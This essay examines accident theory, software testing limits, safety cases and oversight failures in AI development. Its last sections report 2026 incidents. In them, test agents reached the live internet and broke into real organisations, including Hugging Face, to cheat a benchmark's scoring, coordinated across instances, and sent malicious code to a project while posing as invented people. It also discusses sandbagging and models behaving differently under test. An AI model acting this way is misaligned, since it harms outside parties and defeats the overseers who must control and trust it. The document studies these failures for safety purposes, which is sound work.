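
Leveson and colleagues find fault with both theories. Perrow's chart puts aircraft among the riskiest systems, although airliners seldom crash, and it puts mining lower, although mining has always been dangerous. He rated whole industries instead of particular designs, and he admitted that he might have inferred the ratings from a rough idea of how often accidents happened. That is the more damaging point, because the chart then cannot serve as evidence that complexity and coupling cause accidents. The comparison with mining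 is weaker, since Perrow was predicting only system accidents and attributed most accidents in mines to ordinary failures of components. (Leveson and colleagues also hold the accident rate of chemical plants against him, but his chart puts chemical plants among the risky systems.)

Another problem is that experts can apply Perrow's distinction between kinds of accident only after accidents happen, and they disagree about how to classify them. Perrow attributes Chernobyl to large, avoidable mistakes, whereas Kroll and colleagues present it as a disaster in which the components worked as intended.

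The organisations the Berkeley group studied were also less like Three Mile Island than they seemed. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors that barely interact and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. The researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could postpone flying in bad weather. La Porte and a colleague wrote that staff in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". In Perrow's terms, the systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled, so their record does not refute him.

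Leveson's deeper objection is that both theories assume that accidents start with a failure. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, as planned, and the movement produced a brief signal, which was also normal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut off the engines. The craft crashed even though every part had worked as designed. More careful staff or a second copy of each part would not have helped, because the error was in how the designers had fitted the parts together.

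She also rejects Perrow's claim that safeguards tend to make a complex system more complex. Added devices sometimes do, as at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, where a piece of zirconium installed for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless connections or add slack. They can limit an accident's effects without foreseeing every cause, just as a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody knows why it might sink.

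On this view, no technology is bound to have accidents, because designers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make it. They often choose badly because tight coupling tends to be cheaper and faster. Perrow could reply that competition will keep pushing designers towards tight coupling, and Leveson's argument doesn't rule that out.

### The record in aviation and nuclear power

| Activity | Record | Rate |
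|---|---|---|
| Airline flights, 2024 | 7 fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights | 1 in 5.8 million flights |
| Space shuttle, 1981–2011 | 2 losses in 135 flights | 1 in 68 flights |
| Nuclear power stations, since the 1950s | 3 major core meltdowns in about 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 reactor-years |

The rates are not comparable, because a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year and a flight lasts hours. The airline figure also varies widely from year to year because fatal accidents are so rare, with only one in 2023. The nuclear row counts three meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and leaves out those at smaller or experimental reactors such as Fermi. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,300 reactor-years to one in 32,000. The world has more than 400 power reactors, so the observed rate implies a major meltdown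 about every 15 years. Leveson and colleagues note that engineers had calculated a mean time between failures of 10,000 years for reactors of Chernobyl's design.

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from one in 350,000 in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. During those decades investigators published the causes of crashes, regulators turned their findings into rules, and reporting schemes let pilots admit mistakes without punishment. But engines, radar, navigation and simulators also improved. Perrow credits some of the progress to simpler and looser systems, such as jet engines (which are less complex than piston engines) and separate lanes for aircraft. Because these changes happened together, nobody can say how much regulation or investigation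 contributed.

American submarines offer slightly better evidence for strict rules. The US Navy lost sixteen in accidents between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that checks everything that keeps the hull watertight, and has since lost only one, the Scorpion. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy had cut safety work from the Scorpion's overhaul to get it back to sea faster. Submarines also improved in other ways, but the Navy had relaxed its precautions for the one it lost.

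Such regimes can fail. Boeing, under commercial pressure, played down the risks of a new flight-control system on its 737 MAX. It argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, and did not tell pilots about important differences. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Oversight had failed, but regulators still had the authority and the information to ground the whole fleet, and they then did so for well over a year.

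Airlines are good evidence against the claim that human effort is always inadequate, since fallible people made a dangerous technology safe enough for nearly everyone to use. But they did so by learning from crashes, and passengers in the 1970s ran a far higher risk than passengers today. Nuclear power has had far fewer accidents to learn from, and each one was enormously costly.

### Does AI development meet the conditions?

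Dietterich used the Berkeley findings as the basis for his rule that AI should be deployed in high-risk work only if the people and machines together form a high-reliability organisation. He also wants the AI system to look for anomalies in its own behaviour and the team's, combine different models so that one model's error does not decide the outcome, and pass problems beyond its expertise to the right person. It should also watch the team for overconfidence and complacency, and have the power to halt operations.

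Giving a machine the power to stop an operation is reasonable where stopping is safe, as it is for a sailor on a carrier. Combining models helps less if they make the same mistakes, as the programs written by students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Dietterich's note is a proposal and tests none of this. Its standard is also hard to apply, because an organisation can be reliable in one setting and not in another. He cites a report that the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Dulac and colleagues use the same disaster to suggest that combat reduces the reliability researchers see in peacetime.

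Kroll and colleagues focus more on what goes wrong inside organisations. (The "AUC" in their title is the area under the curve, a common measure of a model's accuracy.) They list six lessons they think AI developers have not learned: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. They argue that AI developers treat a good benchmark score as proof of safety, and that safety reviewers cannot veto a release. These warnings are plausible, but they come from comparing past disasters with present habits. Many firms rush and dislike bad news without causing a disaster, so the comparison cannot show how much these habits raise the risk.

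A better test is whether AI developers have the conditions under which other organisations succeeded. They most clearly lack stable technology. Aircraft carriers went through only a few major changes in about 75 years, and air traffic control hardly changed in thirty. AI developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one did not, so experience quickly becomes less useful.

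AI developers cannot claim to know almost everything technical about what they are doing, because they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. But some hazards are familiar. Any competent engineer knows that a program with permission to delete a database may delete it, and can remove that permission without understanding how the model works.

AI systems carry out so many tasks that near misses are plentiful and common errors soon come to light, which gives developers far more feedback than nuclear engineers had. But silent defects give no such feedback, and someone has to collect the near misses. After Bhopal, the US government found that there had been 17 releases at American plants in 20 years that could have been as serious, and that only lucky circumstances had prevented a catastrophe. A developer whose agents often exceed their permissions without causing harm may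 be falsely reassured, as NASA was when shuttles returned safely with damaged seals.

An aircraft carrier in peacetime could easily put safety before output, because its captain lost little by waiting a day. An AI company that delays a model loses sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor. Companies that only use AI also face pressure to put output first. The software company that told its engineers to double their output allowed human review to decline.

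Technology companies have shown that they can restrain themselves. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. A team agrees in advance on an error budget, which is the amount of failure it will accept. If a service uses up its budget, the team postpones new features until the service is stable again. Managers can override the rule, but they must account for it afterwards. This works because outages are easy to count, customers notice them, and the company wants fewer of them. An error budget makes no sense for a failure that nobody could recover from, and it doesn't measure harm to people outside the company.

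The coupling of an AI system, by contrast, is largely up to whoever deploys it. PocketOS had coupled its agent tightly to both its live data and its backups. Working in a separate copy of the project, the same agent would have been about as loosely coupled as a university. But no single firm controls the coupling between firms. In July 2024 a faulty update to one company's security software crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Thousands of organisations now build on models from a handful of developers, so a flaw in one model could reach all of its users at once, however carefully each manages its own staff.

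## Can builders show that a system is safe before they use it?

A developer whose system could do irreversible harm cannot rely on learning from accidents the way airlines did, and needs convincing evidence that the system is safe before anyone uses it. Most of this evidence comes from testing, and some comes from mathematical proof or from written arguments that the tests and proofs are enough.

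### How many clean tests are enough?

A system that fails with probability p on each independent trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n trials in a row. If that chance is 5 per cent or less and the system passes them all anyway, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below p. In general, for a confidence of C, the tester needs

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

trials without a failure. To show that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, n must be at least −2.996 / −0.00010001, or about 30,000. (The 3/n rule for sampling an agent's actions follows from the same formula, because ln(0.05) is close to −3.)

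| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

One failure during the test raises the number of trials needed from 30,000 to about 47,000. The company that makes a thousand irreversible decisions a year, and can tolerate one failure in 100,000, would need 300 years of decisions without a failure to show that it had met its target.

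The calculation is much the same for a system that runs continuously. Showing that it fails less than once per billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies. Regulators commonly set that rate as the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

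In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way round the problem. One option was to fix each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls, and extend the line. One program from an earlier experiment failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough for a flight-control system after 23 fixes. But each fault is rarer than the one before, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

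They did find an exception. If a system handles only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing might be enough. Some AI systems also make important decisions only rarely and can run through simulated ones quickly. But somebody has to judge whether each answer was right, and for a diagnosis or a large code change, that takes far longer than producing the answer.

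Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking how much a clean record should raise a tester's confidence. If the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a one in two chance of running another 1,000 without one, and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. A tester with good prior reasons to expect high reliability can be more confident, but those reasons need evidence too. A developer's past success is weak evidence. Even if a method has worked on all ten projects that used it, similar reasoning gives it only an 11 in 12 chance of working on the next.

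None of this rules out very reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly kept to their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were only because they had used a great many of them.

How much testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can afford. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that even sympathetic readers thought they had claimed a fixed limit. Cheap computers have since made huge numbers of simulated tests possible, so more of the doubt is now about whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

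### When the tests differ from real use

The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. Suppose a coding agent completes 30,000 test tasks without doing damage, but none of them involves a credentials problem like the one at PocketOS. If one real task in 100 involves such a problem, and the agent does damage in one in ten of those, it will do damage in one task in 1,000, which is ten times the rate the tests seemed to rule out.

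An engineer can load a bridge more heavily than traffic ever will and infer that it will carry lighter loads. Engineers can't make this kind of inference about software, because it can fail on one unusual combination of inputs while working on every similar one. Littlewood and Strigini also knew of no way to use software's measured reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

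It is even harder to show that an AI system is safe before it is used. An attacker looks for a single prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, so the model's failure rate on random prompts is a poor measure of its security. Strictly speaking, the count of trials without a failure also starts again with each new version of a model. A capable model may even detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

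### A clean record misread

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented a dangerous beam. AECL relied much more on software in the Therac-25, and a single programmer wrote it. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that he meant "2,700 hours of use". Even if all those hours counted as testing without a failure, they would only rule out failure rates above about one per 900 hours.

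AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹ without justifying the figure.

By March 1986 a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had used its Therac-25 radiation therapy machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients. On 21 March an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, quickly corrected it and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose reading far below the prescribed amount. It often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue. Leveson reports in *Medical Devices* that the patient, who died five months later, may have received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second instead of the prescribed 180.

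AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said that it could not overdose a patient. The centre put it back into service on 7 April, and four days later it overdosed another patient. Nobody traced the problem to the software until after that overdose. The fault appeared only when an operator edited a prescription within a few seconds, so an engineer who typed slowly would not have triggered it.

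According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. That record is about long enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, but AECL, the manufacturer, had assumed a rate of a few in a billion.

The safety record was also worse than it looked. AECL had blamed an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied in February 1986 that this was impossible and that there had been no other incidents. The Therac-20's software had a related fault, but its interlocks prevented any injuries, and nobody noticed the fault until after the Therac-25 accidents. If an AI agent does no harm under close review, a company that then lets it work unsupervised could make the same mistake, because the reviewers may have prevented the harm.

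### What does a proof add?

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test shows only what the program did with the inputs tried. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and then shows by logic that the program always does it. A proof about the Therac-25 might have shown that the beam never reaches X-ray strength unless the part that weakens it is in place, however fast the operator types.

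But a proof shows only that a system meets its specification, which people write and can get wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software followed its specification when it shut off the engines too early. A company might prove that its agent never issues a delete command, but the agent could still erase the database by overwriting it with blanks.

A proof also depends on assumptions, because it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions a standard search routine in the programming language Java that had a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The bug appeared only with very large lists, where a sum became too big for the computer to store. A proof that treated numbers as unlimited in size would have missed the bug.

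Finally, the people and the software that produce a proof can make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini thought in 1993 that better techniques could greatly reduce this problem. By 2011 the tools had improved, but Littlewood and Strigini found that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Proof may also strengthen the wrong part of the process. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat verification, or checking that a system meets its safety requirements, as one of eight steps in engineering a critical system. They report that no modern aircraft has crashed because of a failure in verification, although the industry relies mainly on code review and testing rather than proof. They trace failures to the requirements instead. Before the 737 MAX crashes, for example, nobody had dealt properly with the danger of a single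 faulty sensor.

This comparison only partly applies to AI. Verification works in aviation because engineers understand the software and can take the time to check it. They are much less able to predict how a trained model will behave in a particular case, so for AI both the requirements and the verification are weak.

### How likely is the argument itself to be wrong?

Suppose an expert report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

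P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Say there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. More calculation within the same argument would not help, since even a claimed risk of 10⁻¹² would leave the total at about one in a million.

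More than one argument in 1,000 is probably flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts, where staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be only two in a billion. The formula therefore does not show that every tiny risk estimate is a thousand times too low. A bridge may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. But someone who relies on a very low estimate needs a reason to think the risk would still be low if the argument were flawed. AECL had no such reason, because its analysis left out the software that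 controlled the beam.

A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a one in a million chance that both are, and the total risk in the example falls to two in a billion. But real arguments often share assumptions or data, and people can make the same mistakes without consulting each other, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

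### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. This lets critics challenge specific claims, though it does not guarantee that the argument is sound.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It claimed that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind tested for these abilities and concluded that the model did not have enough of them.

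Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* in April. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, and they tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of the case's writers. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, but found that the argument did not establish its main claim.

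The case did not define severe harm or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked essentially the same thing, which was whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. The model might also have been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, which DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out.

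The reviewers' most important objection is to DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. DeepMind argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing so. Barrett and colleagues found no real evidence for this in the case. DeepMind had not specified who would review the model's work, how quickly they could intervene or how they could shut it down. The reviewers also doubted the comparison with employees. An AI model works faster, many copies can make the same mistake at once, and together they may produce more than people can review. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection. If AI also helps to write the software that monitors it, the oversight is no longer independent.

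Their counterexamples are less convincing. In one, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty code sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes. That loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The damage from the security update that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 does exceed it. Both cases were accidents, so they show that ordinary checks can let through a very damaging change, but they are weaker evidence of whether those checks would stop deliberate sabotage.

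It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and the reviewers judged it by the stricter standard. They called its gaps typical of the field. They found that the published argument did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, not that the model was dangerous.

### What would a guarantee mean?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI or guarantee that it is safe, and by a guarantee he means certainty. He says that nobody can predict everything a more capable system will do, and that whatever verifies the system would need verifying too. He also imagines an AI that must obey every order and is told to disobey. That puzzle shows only that perfect obedience makes no sense, and an AI doesn't need to be perfectly obedient to be safe. His point about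 verification is stronger, but it applies equally to aircraft, and it supports the modest conclusion that people cannot guarantee safety. To show that their efforts will be inadequate, he has to add that a failure could kill everyone, which leaves very little room for error.

The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, combines a mathematical model of the world, a formal specification of what is safe and a verifier that checks the AI's behaviour against both. Its supporters want "high-assurance quantitative guarantees", which are weaker than certainty. An example is a proof that the chance of harm is below a stated figure if the model of the world is accurate. In Ord's formula, that figure is P(X | A). The approach looks most promising where the physics is well understood, as in controlling a power grid. Modelling the effects of an AI that advises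 millions of people looks much harder.

Bloomfield and Rushby think the programme improves on the weak assurance they see elsewhere in AI, but object that it covers only three of their eight steps. It does not explicitly address finding hazards, checking that the safety requirements deal with them, or arguing that the whole process was sufficient. In their experience, these steps are the hardest and the most likely to fail. Bloomfield also helped to review DeepMind's case, so the two critiques are not independent. He and Rushby suggest enforcing limits with a simpler, separate system, as nuclear plants do for pressure and temperature. Engineers can then concentrate on proving that this system works, if they know which limits are safe.

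*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any intellectual work a person can. The writer once worked alongside engineers who built equipment for nuclear missiles and a solar probe. Those engineers had an exact specification of what each part had to do and in what conditions, and they understood the parts well enough to predict their test results. In this sense, a guarantee is a well-founded prediction that a system will work the first time in conditions nobody can fully reproduce. The writer argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of. The writer still considers these engineering practices the bare minimum for a system that must work the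 first time, but does not know how to apply them to AGI.

One commenter on the post recommends aiming for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as resisting certain kinds of hacking. The post's writer answers that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at speed in cold rain. Another commenter hopes to build a reliable whole from many imperfect AI systems that check one another. That would help only if the systems' failures were reasonably independent, which is doubtful for copies of the same model.

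*AI demands unprecedented reliability*, another forum post, sets an even higher standard. It says a perfect track record is necessary but not enough, and that safety methods must deal with every possible failure, including those nobody has named. No technology has ever met that standard. A commenter proposes assuming that containment will eventually fail and preparing a simple fallback. Some nuclear plants, for example, have a floor shaped to spread out a molten core.

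Littlewood and Strigini write that when builders cannot show that a system meets its safety target, society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence that it is safe, or openly accept a less demanding target, at least at first. They regard accepting a less demanding target as a political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their evidence can prove.

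## How reliable have AI developers and testers been?

If developers cannot show in advance that a system is safe, they have to notice quickly when it goes wrong. In the summer and autumn of 2026, several developers published detailed accounts of their own failures, which show what people missed and for how long. Most of these failures happened during tests, with some of the safeguards that protect customers switched off.

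### Two early failures at OpenAI

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A change to the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that people rated worst. The same bug reversed a penalty for unnatural writing, which kept the text fluent instead of letting it become gibberish. The researchers had told raters to mark down sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, who describe the incident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), were asleep during the run and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the training, as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

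That was a slip in Reason's sense, because the plan was right, whereas the GPT-4o release of April 2025 was a mistake, because the plan itself was wrong. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the updated version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, saw by the 27th that something was wrong, and began withdrawing it on the 28th. It then promised to let such doubts block a release even when the numbers are good.

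### A connection nobody checked

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all three incidents to tests built by Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for several developers. Each test required a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a piece of hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

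The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not look for such cases until OpenAI disclosed a break-in of its own on 21 July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped its security tests the same day, found all three incidents by the next day and started notifying the victims on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic acknowledges that the two firms in a position to discover the open connection could both have checked it beforehand or read the records more thoroughly.

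Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Muncaster (2026) reported the case on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, mainly because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were part of a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. It regretted basing such strong claims on what the models wrote. AECL had similarly blamed a Therac-25 overdose on a faulty switch,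 which was easy to replace. Anthropic corrected its explanation within weeks, before the first version could do much damage.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since April it had been strengthening its security and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but in doing so it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, check that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor the test as it runs.

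According to the same post, by the spring Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments for people to review, but some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide what it is doing. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

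Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations, and that the developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular replied that no model had broken out of its test environment and that it had no unresolved problems. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a weakness at a company it did not name, but did not confirm a report that the model had also altered that company's internal systems. Developers hire outside testers partly for an independent check, but if they all hire the same tester, one misconfiguration can affect all of them, which makes it a common-mode error of the kind Sagan warned about.

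### The warnings OpenAI had

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and they attacked mainly to learn how its automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat.

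OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, shows how many chances staff had to stop this.

- Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
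- On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to the software's maker.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests.
- Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
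- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and on the 20th it connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly.

The discovery came 55 days after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

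Dekker would ask how the situation looked at the time. On 27 June the staff were dealing with a hacking test, in which an agent that probes a network may appear to be doing what the test requires. They correctly identified the activity but misjudged how much it mattered. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents had seized control of a system outside the test. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. Much as NASA had done with its damaged seals, the leaders seem to have treated the event as a software flaw they could repair rather than as evidence of what the agents would do next.

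There were latent conditions too. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. After the incident, OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar cheating during training, and that the cheating had become more common as training went on.

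OpenAI has since changed its rules. The most serious alerts now summon staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test run because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they need a reason to let it continue, whereas NASA's managers demanded a reason not to launch Challenger. The rule will waste a lot of time if most alerts are false, and tired staff may be tempted to declare them false, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

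OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring works, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the claim.

### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had its own incident between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. AISI refers to a single challenge in one part of its summary, but to two in its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026).

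AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement soon enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some of the instructions also led agents to believe that they could not finish the task within its limits, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

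AISI had no live monitoring designed for the tests. Its general security monitoring flagged an unusual transfer of data on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August. It is now restricting internet access, adding live monitoring, checking that tasks can be solved as intended and searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people who urged the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Another person, who suspected the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. Human review succeeded here even though nobody had warned either of them. But they had advantages that an engineer supervising agents often lacks. The code came from a stranger, they weren't relying on an automated aid that had usually been right,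 and the maintainer could refuse the code without delaying a project of their own. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier.

AISI's agents began taking unsanctioned actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and one day after Anthropic had identified incidents of its own. One of Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, the model behind 17 of AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, and neither its post nor AISI's summary mentions a private warning before then. Publishing within six days was quick, but it was too late to help AISI.

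### How long did people take to notice?

| Case | Main human or organisational cause | Who noticed | Time to notice | Time from then until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward, 2019 | Coding slip, with nobody watching overnight | The researchers | Hours | Reported later in a research paper |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good metrics outweighed testers' doubts | Users and OpenAI | About 2 days | About 2 days |
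| Anthropic's first three incidents, 2026 | Misunderstanding with a contractor, which neither side caught | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | The same open connection, then an incomplete search | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About 7 months | Under 6 weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Staff underestimated earlier warnings | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days for OpenAI | 1 day |
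| AISI's tests, July 2026 | Outdated judgement about internet access, with no live monitoring | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | 7 days |

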